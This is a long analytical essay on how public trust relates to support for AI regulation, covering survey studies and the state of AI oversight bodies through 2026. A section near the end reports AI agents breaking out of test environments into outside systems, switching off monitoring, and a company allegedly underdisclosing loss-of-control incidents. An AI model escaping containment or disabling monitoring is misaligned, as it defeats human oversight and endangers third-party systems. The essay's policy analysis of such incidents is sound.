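Bullock and colleagues averaged three questions into an index of trust in government. One asked how far people trusted governments as part of the AI system. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively. Someone who believes the government could close a data centre, but fears it would do so to punish a political opponent, would score high on the last two questions.

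Bullock and colleagues included these questions because competence is part of trust. But a government can have the power to act without the skill to act well or any concern for the public. The questions about power also overlap with support for regulation, the outcome the researchers were trying to predict. Few people will support a regulation they consider unenforceable, so believing that rules can be enforced would correlate with supporting them even if trust made no difference.

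When Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the direct question about trust, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for slowing AI and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans. With perceived risk included, both were 0.08. These are only just distinguishable from zero. Bullock and colleagues emphasise that the direction stayed the same and warn against reading too much into their index. The size of the drop matters more here, because it means over half of the original link depended on beliefs about what governments have the power to do.

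### A link that appears only after adjustment

The unadjusted correlations between trust in governments and support for slowing AI are near zero or negative, so even the smaller coefficient does not mean that people who trust governments are more eager than others to slow AI.

| Measure of trust in government | Correlation with support for slowing AI | Correlation with support for bans |
|---|---|---|
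| Three-question index | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Direct question only | −0.28 | −0.20 |

Overall, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing or banning AI. But among people with the same trust in AI companies and AI systems, those who trusted governments more were more supportive. This reversal, which statisticians call suppression, occurs because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and systems, and those who trust AI companies and systems more tend to support restrictions less.

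An invented population of 1,000 people shows how this works.

| Whom they trust | Number of people | Share who support slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government nor companies | 400 | 70% |
| Government only | 100 | 85% |
| Companies only | 100 | 45% |
| Both | 400 | 60% |

Among people who distrust companies, 85% of those who trust the government support slowing AI, compared with 70% of those who distrust it. The difference is also 15 points among people who trust companies. Yet overall support is the same among people who trust the government and people who distrust it, at 325 of 500 in each group, because most people who trust the government also trust companies, which goes with 25 points less support.

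The real data closely follow this pattern. The published correlations among the index, the other two kinds of trust, and support produce a coefficient of 0.23 for slowing AI and 0.19 for bans, without any information on age, income or politics.

Whether the adjusted or the simple figure is more useful depends on how trust changes. If people lost trust in government alone, the adjusted figure suggests support for slowing AI would fall slightly. If they lost trust in institutions generally, support might not fall at all. In the example, people who trust neither institution are 10 points more supportive than people who trust both. Among Democrats, confidence in both the government and the companies on AI fell between 2024 and 2026, so the two declines may have had opposite effects on their support. All this assumes that trust influences support, which a survey taken at one time cannot prove.

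### Why general confidence showed no link

Lundgren and Tallberg asked about respondents' general confidence in their national government. A person may think well of a government for its handling of pensions or crime without knowing whether it could inspect an AI company. Bullock and colleagues asked about governments' role in AI, which is closer to the decision respondents then had to make.

The two studies also asked about support for different policies. A person can agree that AI requires regulation while imagining light rules that the companies themselves would welcome. Slowing AI or banning its most advanced forms is plainly against the companies' interests, so trust in companies should matter more to support for those measures. Consistent with this, trust in technology companies had a correlation of only 0.04 with support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's data, so it could suppress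 almost none of the relationship between trust in government and support. That correlation was 0.06, and would be about 0.05 with trust in companies held constant.

Political change may have contributed too. For an American in 2023, trusting the government meant trusting President Biden's administration, which favoured some AI rules. By December 2025 it meant trusting President Trump's, which opposed most of them. People who trust their government could now be less supportive of regulation in the United States and more supportive in China, where the state regulates AI extensively. Lundgren and Tallberg give one estimate for all seven countries, so opposite national patterns would cancel out.

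The correlation may also look weak partly because some respondents answered carelessly, which usually makes correlations look smaller. About 39% failed a demanding attention check. Lundgren and Tallberg had specified most of their experiment before collecting the data, but not the analysis of who supports regulation, which was exploratory.

The differences in wording are probably the most important of these explanations. They can account for the lack of a link with trust in either companies or government, whereas a change of president explains only the result for government. The results are therefore compatible. General confidence in government is a poor predictor of whether someone thinks AI needs rules, but among people equally wary of the industry, those who believe governments can control AI are more likely to support strict measures.

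### Who should regulate, and for what purpose

The main part of Lundgren and Tallberg's study was a conjoint experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

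Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Having governments develop the rules added about 3 points, as did making the rules international. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety over innovation, because about 43% of the pairs contained two proposals with the same aim. When only one of the two aimed at safety, respondents must have chosen it about 61% of the time.

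| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Germany | 21 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| United States | 17 points | 3 points | no clear preference |
| South Africa | 14 points | no clear preference | 7 points |
| Brazil | 9 points | −3 points | 5 points |
| India | no clear preference | no clear preference | 5 points |
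| China | no clear preference | 10 points | −4 points |

An AI treaty would depend most on the United States and China, the two countries where respondents did not prefer international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans were indifferent. Neither result amounts to strong opposition. Americans cared far more about whether a proposal aimed at safety than about whether it was international, so they might still support a treaty they saw as protecting them. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, at 5 points.

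Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, defined as respondents with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with people who had none of these characteristics. These elites are a much broader group than the leaders whom Tallberg and other colleagues interviewed about international organisations. The elites' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules.

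Part of this gap may be due to where the elites lived. Under the study's income brackets, 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China also had the weakest preferences for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government. A comparison within each country would show how much of the gap remains.

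Splitting the respondents by trust produced a more consistent pattern than the analysis of general support did. People with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules over rules from technology firms. This preference was weaker among people with more confidence in technology companies, although they still leaned slightly towards government. People with more confidence in the United Nations had a slightly stronger preference for international rules.

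Trust therefore seems to influence whom people want to regulate AI more than whether they want regulation. This is plausible, since people who consider AI dangerous can want rules whatever they think of the government, but it is hard to choose a regulator without an opinion of the government. The evidence is only suggestive, because these comparisons were exploratory too and Lundgren and Tallberg made several of them. Differences between countries could also contribute to the gap. If Chinese respondents were more common among those with high confidence in government, their strong preference for state control would widen it.

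To turn a general wish for safety into law, a legislature has to name a regulator. People who agree that AI companies should meet strict standards may disagree about whether a government department or an industry body should enforce them, and that disagreement could delay a law they all want.

### Trust and the sense of danger

Trust in government might also reduce demand for rules by making AI seem less threatening. In both studies, people who trusted government more perceived less risk from AI, with correlations of −0.31 for Bullock and colleagues' direct question and −0.26 in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Trust could then make regulation seem both more workable and less necessary, and the two effects might largely cancel out.

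Flanders and Nungsari examined how trust relates to opinions of AI, using provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and about 57% of those who gave an opinion said it was good. It did not ask about rules for AI, so the data can only show whether people with more trust view AI more favourably.

The relationship between trust in institutions and opinions of AI varied between groups. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. In some groups, people who considered their country's institutions competent and honest were more favourable to AI than others in the same group. But the group most favourable to AI, in which 62% said it was good, had relatively weak confidence in institutions. In a group that stood out for trusting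 institutions, 56% said AI was good, which was close to the average. In a separate model that predicted opinions of AI from hundreds of survey answers, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots sometimes pointed towards an unfavourable opinion.

General optimism about science and technology was a much better predictor than any form of trust. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, although its strength varied.

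Flanders and Nungsari suggest that trust might matter in two ways. Some people may like AI because they trust institutions to manage it, while others may like it because they distrust the people in charge and hope that machines will be fairer or more honest. The survey cannot test either idea, since it did not ask whether AI should assist officials or replace them. If the second attitude is common, it would complicate AI oversight, because people who hold it would have little faith in the officials supervising the machines.

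### Which prediction the results favour

According to the theory of trust as a shortcut, people who distrust the government should oppose rules that require something of them. According to Aghion and colleagues, people who distrust both government and business should want regulation anyway. Bullock and colleagues' coefficients allow a rough check of these predictions. The table shows predicted support for slowing AI among people who are one standard deviation above or below average in the kinds of trust named, and average in everything else. Support is given in standard deviations from its average.

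| Kind of person | Prediction using the three-question index | Prediction using the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts governments, distrusts companies and AI | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Distrusts governments, companies and AI | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Distrusts governments and companies, has average trust in AI | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Distrusts governments, trusts companies and AI | −0.87 | −0.68 |

People who distrust governments, companies and AI are more supportive of slowing AI than the average person, as Aghion and colleagues would expect. But most of their extra support is associated with distrust of AI. Distrust of governments and companies alone is associated with little difference in support, because the two coefficients nearly cancel. The calculation assumes that each kind of trust has the same association with support regardless of the others, which Bullock and colleagues did not test.

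The results fit best with the idea that people weigh the government against the companies and favour whichever they fear less. Trust in government and trust in companies had opposite associations with support for slowing AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents leaned towards the kind of regulator they trusted. With the index, the coefficients for governments and companies are almost equal in size, as if people subtracted one score from the other. With the direct question, the coefficient for companies is more than twice as large as the one for governments, which favours Czeglédi's view over simple subtraction.

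The shortcut theory has had a weaker test. It implies that trust in government should matter more for a ban than for a slowdown, because people would give up more under a ban. The coefficients on trust were no larger for bans. But neither study described a price or a delay that would come with any rule, so respondents could support the strictest measures without thinking about what they would lose.

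Research on climate policy, where such costs are familiar, also gives the theory little support. *Political trust and climate policy choice*, which used a conjoint experiment, found little evidence that trust changes how people respond to a policy's cost to the economy, its complexity or the time it takes. Trust also made little difference to whether people preferred proposals from the government or from experts. However, people with high trust were less likely to choose policies that pass costs to future generations, so trust may affect whether people accept some kinds of sacrifice.

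Perceived danger predicted support more strongly than trust did in both AI studies. Its coefficients of 0.49 and 0.59 probably overstate its influence, because agreeing that AI is likely to cause human extinction is close to agreeing that its development should stop. The difference from trust is still large enough to suggest that a serious accident would change opinion on AI rules more than a gradual loss of trust would. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where perceived risks and major events have strongly affected opinion on regulation.

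### What a decisive study would need

Researchers should first separate the beliefs that the index combined. They could ask, in separate questions, whether the government can enforce AI rules, whether its officials understand the technology, and whether those officials would act in the public's interest. In the same survey, they should ask about AI companies and whichever body would do the regulating. Respondents should answer before they see any proposals, so that their opinion of a proposal cannot influence their stated trust.

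Respondents would then choose between proposals that vary in regulator, safeguards, and price or waiting time, the last of which is needed to test the shortcut theory. Jeannet, Heidland and Ruhs examined safeguards in a conjoint experiment on asylum policy in eight European countries. They reasoned that a policy's limits and conditions can reassure people who do not trust the authorities to run it. An AI law could similarly include an outside audit of the regulator, a right of appeal or an expiry date. If these features appealed mainly to distrustful people, a legislature could win support for AI rules without first restoring trust.

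Such a study is affordable. Lundgren and Tallberg's American sample of about 2,000 people was large enough to measure the influence of each feature to within about 1.5 points. If half of a similar sample trusted the government and half did not, researchers could expect to detect a difference of about four points between the halves in how much a price reduced support. Studying smaller groups, such as people who trust companies but not the government, would require more respondents.

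To find out whether trust causes support for AI rules, researchers would also have to change people's trust. Peyton did this in studying support for redistribution, using material about corruption. For AI, researchers could randomly assign people to read accurate reports of a regulator's successes or failures, then see whether support for a costly rule changed along with trust. Surveying the same Americans before and after the presidency next changes party would add evidence from a much larger shift in trust. But the new president might also change AI policy, so the survey could not replace the experiment.

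## What has happened to AI oversight bodies since 2023

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Three years later, the European Union can demand access to AI models and fine their developers, and two American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The British and American institutes still work only with companies that agree to cooperate, and no international body has the right to inspect AI developers.

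| Body or law | Stage reached by December 2026 | Where trust matters most |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and AI Office | Adopted, with first checks on compliance | Between developers and the AI Office |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Access by agreement, with no federal safety law | Between developers and the federal government |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Adopted; California's is in force, New York's starts in January 2027 | Between citizens, companies and state governments |
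| UK AI Security Institute | Access by agreement | Between developers and the institute |
| Institute network, summits and UN bodies | Discussion and joint research | Between governments |

Distrust could explain why most of these bodies are weak, but so could competition with China, company lobbying, a change of governing party or a shortage of experts. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, so their votes and signatures are a useful check on what they say.

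### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that describes one way to meet these duties.

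OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Distrust of the regulator may have contributed to Meta's refusal, since vague wording worries a company more if it expects officials to interpret it harshly. But xAI's choice looks more like self-interest than distrust, because it accepted the chapter under which it would tell officials the most about its dangerous models and rejected the one on copyright, which might have limited its training data.

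The EU later postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the official reason is that companies need standards and support measures to be in place first.

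Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who helped steer the changes through Parliament, presented them as a way to keep technology companies in Europe, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* (2026). Both explanations can be true, because the missing standards gave companies a good argument for the delay they wanted.

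The table shows how Parliament's political groups voted on the final text on 16 June 2026, using the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
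| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Three groups further to the right | 33 | 6 | 135 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Distrust of the EU does not seem to have caused the postponement, since most of the votes for it came from groups that broadly support European integration. The centre-right, Socialists, liberals and Greens cast 88% of the votes in favour, and most members further to the right abstained. The vote is imperfect evidence, because the same text banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, a ban few politicians would want to oppose.

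EU governments gave final approval to the changes on 29 June, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports. The changes did not weaken the rules for general-purpose models. They also allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those rules, to make on-site inspections when it supervises AI systems built on such models. European politicians gave businesses more time to comply with the rules on ordinary uses of AI while slightly strengthening oversight of the leading developers.

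The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amended Act requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money but sets no figure for either.

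On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it depends less on what developers choose to report. It has moved up Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid from friendly conversation to formal questions, but has not yet imposed penalties.

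### Washington's voluntary agreements

The American institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, a small part of the Commerce Department that tested models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that its standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to enforce them. It still tests models by agreement, and now also compares Chinese systems with American ones. The change came with a new president, while most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, so party control explains it better than public distrust does.

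In 2026 the administration returned to AI oversight after the arrival of new models that could find serious weaknesses in software. An early draft of an executive order would have asked developers to let the government review such models for 90 days before release. Newsday reported that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order does not compel companies to share anything, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that it forbids officials to treat the review as a licence.

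Trump cited competition with China, but that does not fully explain the shorter review, because even the 90-day version was voluntary and a company in a hurry could have declined it. Many AI companies had wanted a shorter period, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. They may also have feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice. The Democratic congressman Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review" (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

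The administration finished a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help hackers. But without seeing the framework, outsiders could not tell whether the tests were demanding or whether a company had passed them.

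On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from breaking into other systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to oversee safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

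The federal government and the AI companies evidently trust each other. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave the committee $25 million. The donations may not have changed policy, since Trump had opposed most AI rules from his first day back in office. But they make it more plausible that the government trusts the companies too much than too little.

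### Congress and the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who proposed removing it, argued that technology companies would keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives until Congress passed its own protections. Distrust of companies thus helped to preserve state regulation, as the demand theory predicts. Senators' opposition to the freeze was weaker than the margin suggests, because many joined Blackburn only after a compromise had collapsed. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

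California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not punish employees who reveal serious dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, saying it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations.

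New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the act in December 2025. Technology companies had lobbied against the act and could cite California's $1 million maximum as a precedent, while voters had shown no sign of wanting lower fines.

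With fines this small, oversight still depends heavily on trust in developers. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous model, reporting cost at least $10 million because it delayed the release. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that cost, even if the state discovered every violation. A company would need other reasons to report, such as its reputation, its employees or fear of a larger lawsuit.

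In 2026, members of Congress tried to replace state AI laws with federal ones. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft in September went further. It would also have overridden state laws, but it would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe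 models*, 2026).

Distrust of the federal government probably made this bargain harder to reach. A Democrat who accepted it would give up laws that California and New York could enforce in return for powers that the Trump administration might never use. But giving up those laws would be a real loss under any president, so opponents could have rejected the bargain without distrusting Trump.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but that the result could still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

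### Britain's testing institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has tested many leading models before release. In February 2025, ministers changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, leaving bias and free speech to others. It has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it cannot require developers to hand over their models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest one.

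The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election, but its government repeatedly delayed the bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. Britain also wanted American investment in data centres. Public distrust of the British government seems to have had little to do with the delays.

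Developers may show their failures more willingly to an institute that cannot fine them, as pilots do under NASA's reporting scheme. But the British testers cannot offer a waiver of penalties in return, and a developer that stays away loses only some goodwill and free advice. A legal duty to submit models could solve this without giving the institute the power to punish, if a separate regulator enforced the duty.

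### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have met at AI summits since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. Who signed what is better evidence of their willingness to cooperate than the speeches are.

| Decision | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration on AI risks, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
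| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 votes to 2 | Voted against | Voted for |
| Call for a new body to verify compliance, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations imposed no binding limits, so by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning, signing them proves little about trust. China supported every proposal except the one that mentioned verification, as one would expect of a government that wanted to appear cooperative without accepting inspectors. It may also have had other objections to that proposal, which came from a group made up mostly of American allies.

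The United States objected mainly to the idea of an international authority. In Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could destroy the industry. A year later, American diplomats called the UN panel an overreach of the organisation's powers, although its 40 scientists can only assess evidence and publish reports. Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that it lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security.

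The UN General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create the panel and a Global Dialogue, an annual meeting where every government can discuss AI rules. Singapore has since proposed a UN convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. The panel and the Dialogue give poorer countries a say, which matters because people in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiments had more confidence in organisations where powerful countries did not decide everything. But the most advanced developers are American and Chinese, and neither country has agreed to let anyone check its developers.

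The United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, the EU and five others formed the network of AI institutes in 2024 to develop shared methods of testing models. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. Members can run the same test and compare results without revealing how any company trains its models, so their cooperation requires little trust. The network could develop the methods an inspectorate would need, even while governments refused to create one.

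### How politicians responded to the AI break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. If a serious scare were enough to overcome distrust or lobbying, new laws should have followed.

Officials mostly used powers they already had. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged that the documents the companies published voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

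*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before the company puts it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes during a test. If it does not, the obstacle is a gap in the law, which more trust in the AI Office would not close.

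California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and endangered it by testing models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

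OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. If the state wins, developers may report more for fear of being punished for concealing incidents, but they may also publish less, because anything they admit could end up in a complaint. Neither California nor the EU has promised AI developers the kind of protection pilots get for honest reports.

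The incidents had a visible but limited effect on federal politicians. The accord of 29 September mentions hacking directly. The House draft from before the break-in relied on audits, whereas the Senate draft that appeared two months after it would have let the government block a model. Different people wrote the two drafts, so the break-in may not have caused the difference. Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December.

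Polls cannot show whether the incidents increased public support for oversight. Annenberg's summer survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced the break-in, and there is no later round to compare it with. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but large majorities had already wanted stricter rules in spring. The change among regulators was clearer, as both the AI Office and California stopped relying on what the companies chose to tell them.

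### Oversight that needs little public trust

A legislature can try to design oversight that works even when people distrust politicians and companies. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good technical results alone will not make people accept an authority. In his view, they also need to see that a body they recognise made the rules, understand its reasons, and be able to challenge its decisions. Company procedures can meet some of these conditions. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, but it cannot explain why Meta should have such power over public debate. By the same reasoning, evaluators inside AI companies can improve a developer's decisions without giving it the right to make them for everyone. Abiri's argument is theoretical, and he does not claim that law can create trust.

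**Independent regulators** are meant to keep decisions away from politicians whom much of the public distrusts. None of the main AI bodies has this independence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, the British institute to a ministry and the AI Office to the European Commission, and the British and American governments changed their institutes' missions within months of each other. Legal independence does not fully protect a regulator either. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, although by law a president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. An AI regulator would be safer with its own source of income and a board chosen by both parties, but a determined president could still try to remove the board's members.

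Published test results let outsiders judge a model without relying on the developer's word. They help most when the tester has no stake in the result. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and much easier to hijack than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese reader would have reason to doubt them, as would anyone who thought the department wanted to promote American products. Joint tests by several countries' institutes would be more convincing, especially if they published enough detail for others to repeat them.

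**Courts and liability** do not depend on a company's consent. A judge can order a company to produce documents, and the number of incidents in the California complaint came from an official investigation that included a subpoena. The public also trusts courts more than governments, according to the OECD's figures. But courts act after the harm, and their decisions are hard to predict. California's consumer law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities. The total would be about $265,000 if a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, but it could reach billions if the court counted each misled Californian, as courts have sometimes done in deceptive advertising cases.

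There is some evidence that lawsuits change what AI companies do. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Journalists and politicians were also pressing the company at the time, so the suit may not have been the only cause. Passing new liability rules is harder. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect that governments and Parliament would agree.

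**Citizens' assemblies** bring together randomly chosen people to hear experts and recommend policies. They appeal to people who distrust politicians, because the members do not need votes or donations. They can help with questions that parties are afraid to address. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But assemblies can also fail when governments don't follow through. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had used their work.

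Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far had little influence. In early 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI and the EU's policy on it, but EU negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act.

None of the four arrangements has a good before-and-after measurement of public trust in AI oversight. A regulator could easily get one by asking the same people how much they trust AI oversight before and after it publishes a critical test result. The best evidence that any of the arrangements helps get rules adopted is from California, where an expert group's advice helped SB 53 become law after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. An assembly might help get rules adopted on questions that experts cannot settle, such as how long people would wait for a new model while officials tested it. The French experience suggests that a government should hold the assembly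 before drafting the law, and should promise in advance only to answer each recommendation publicly.
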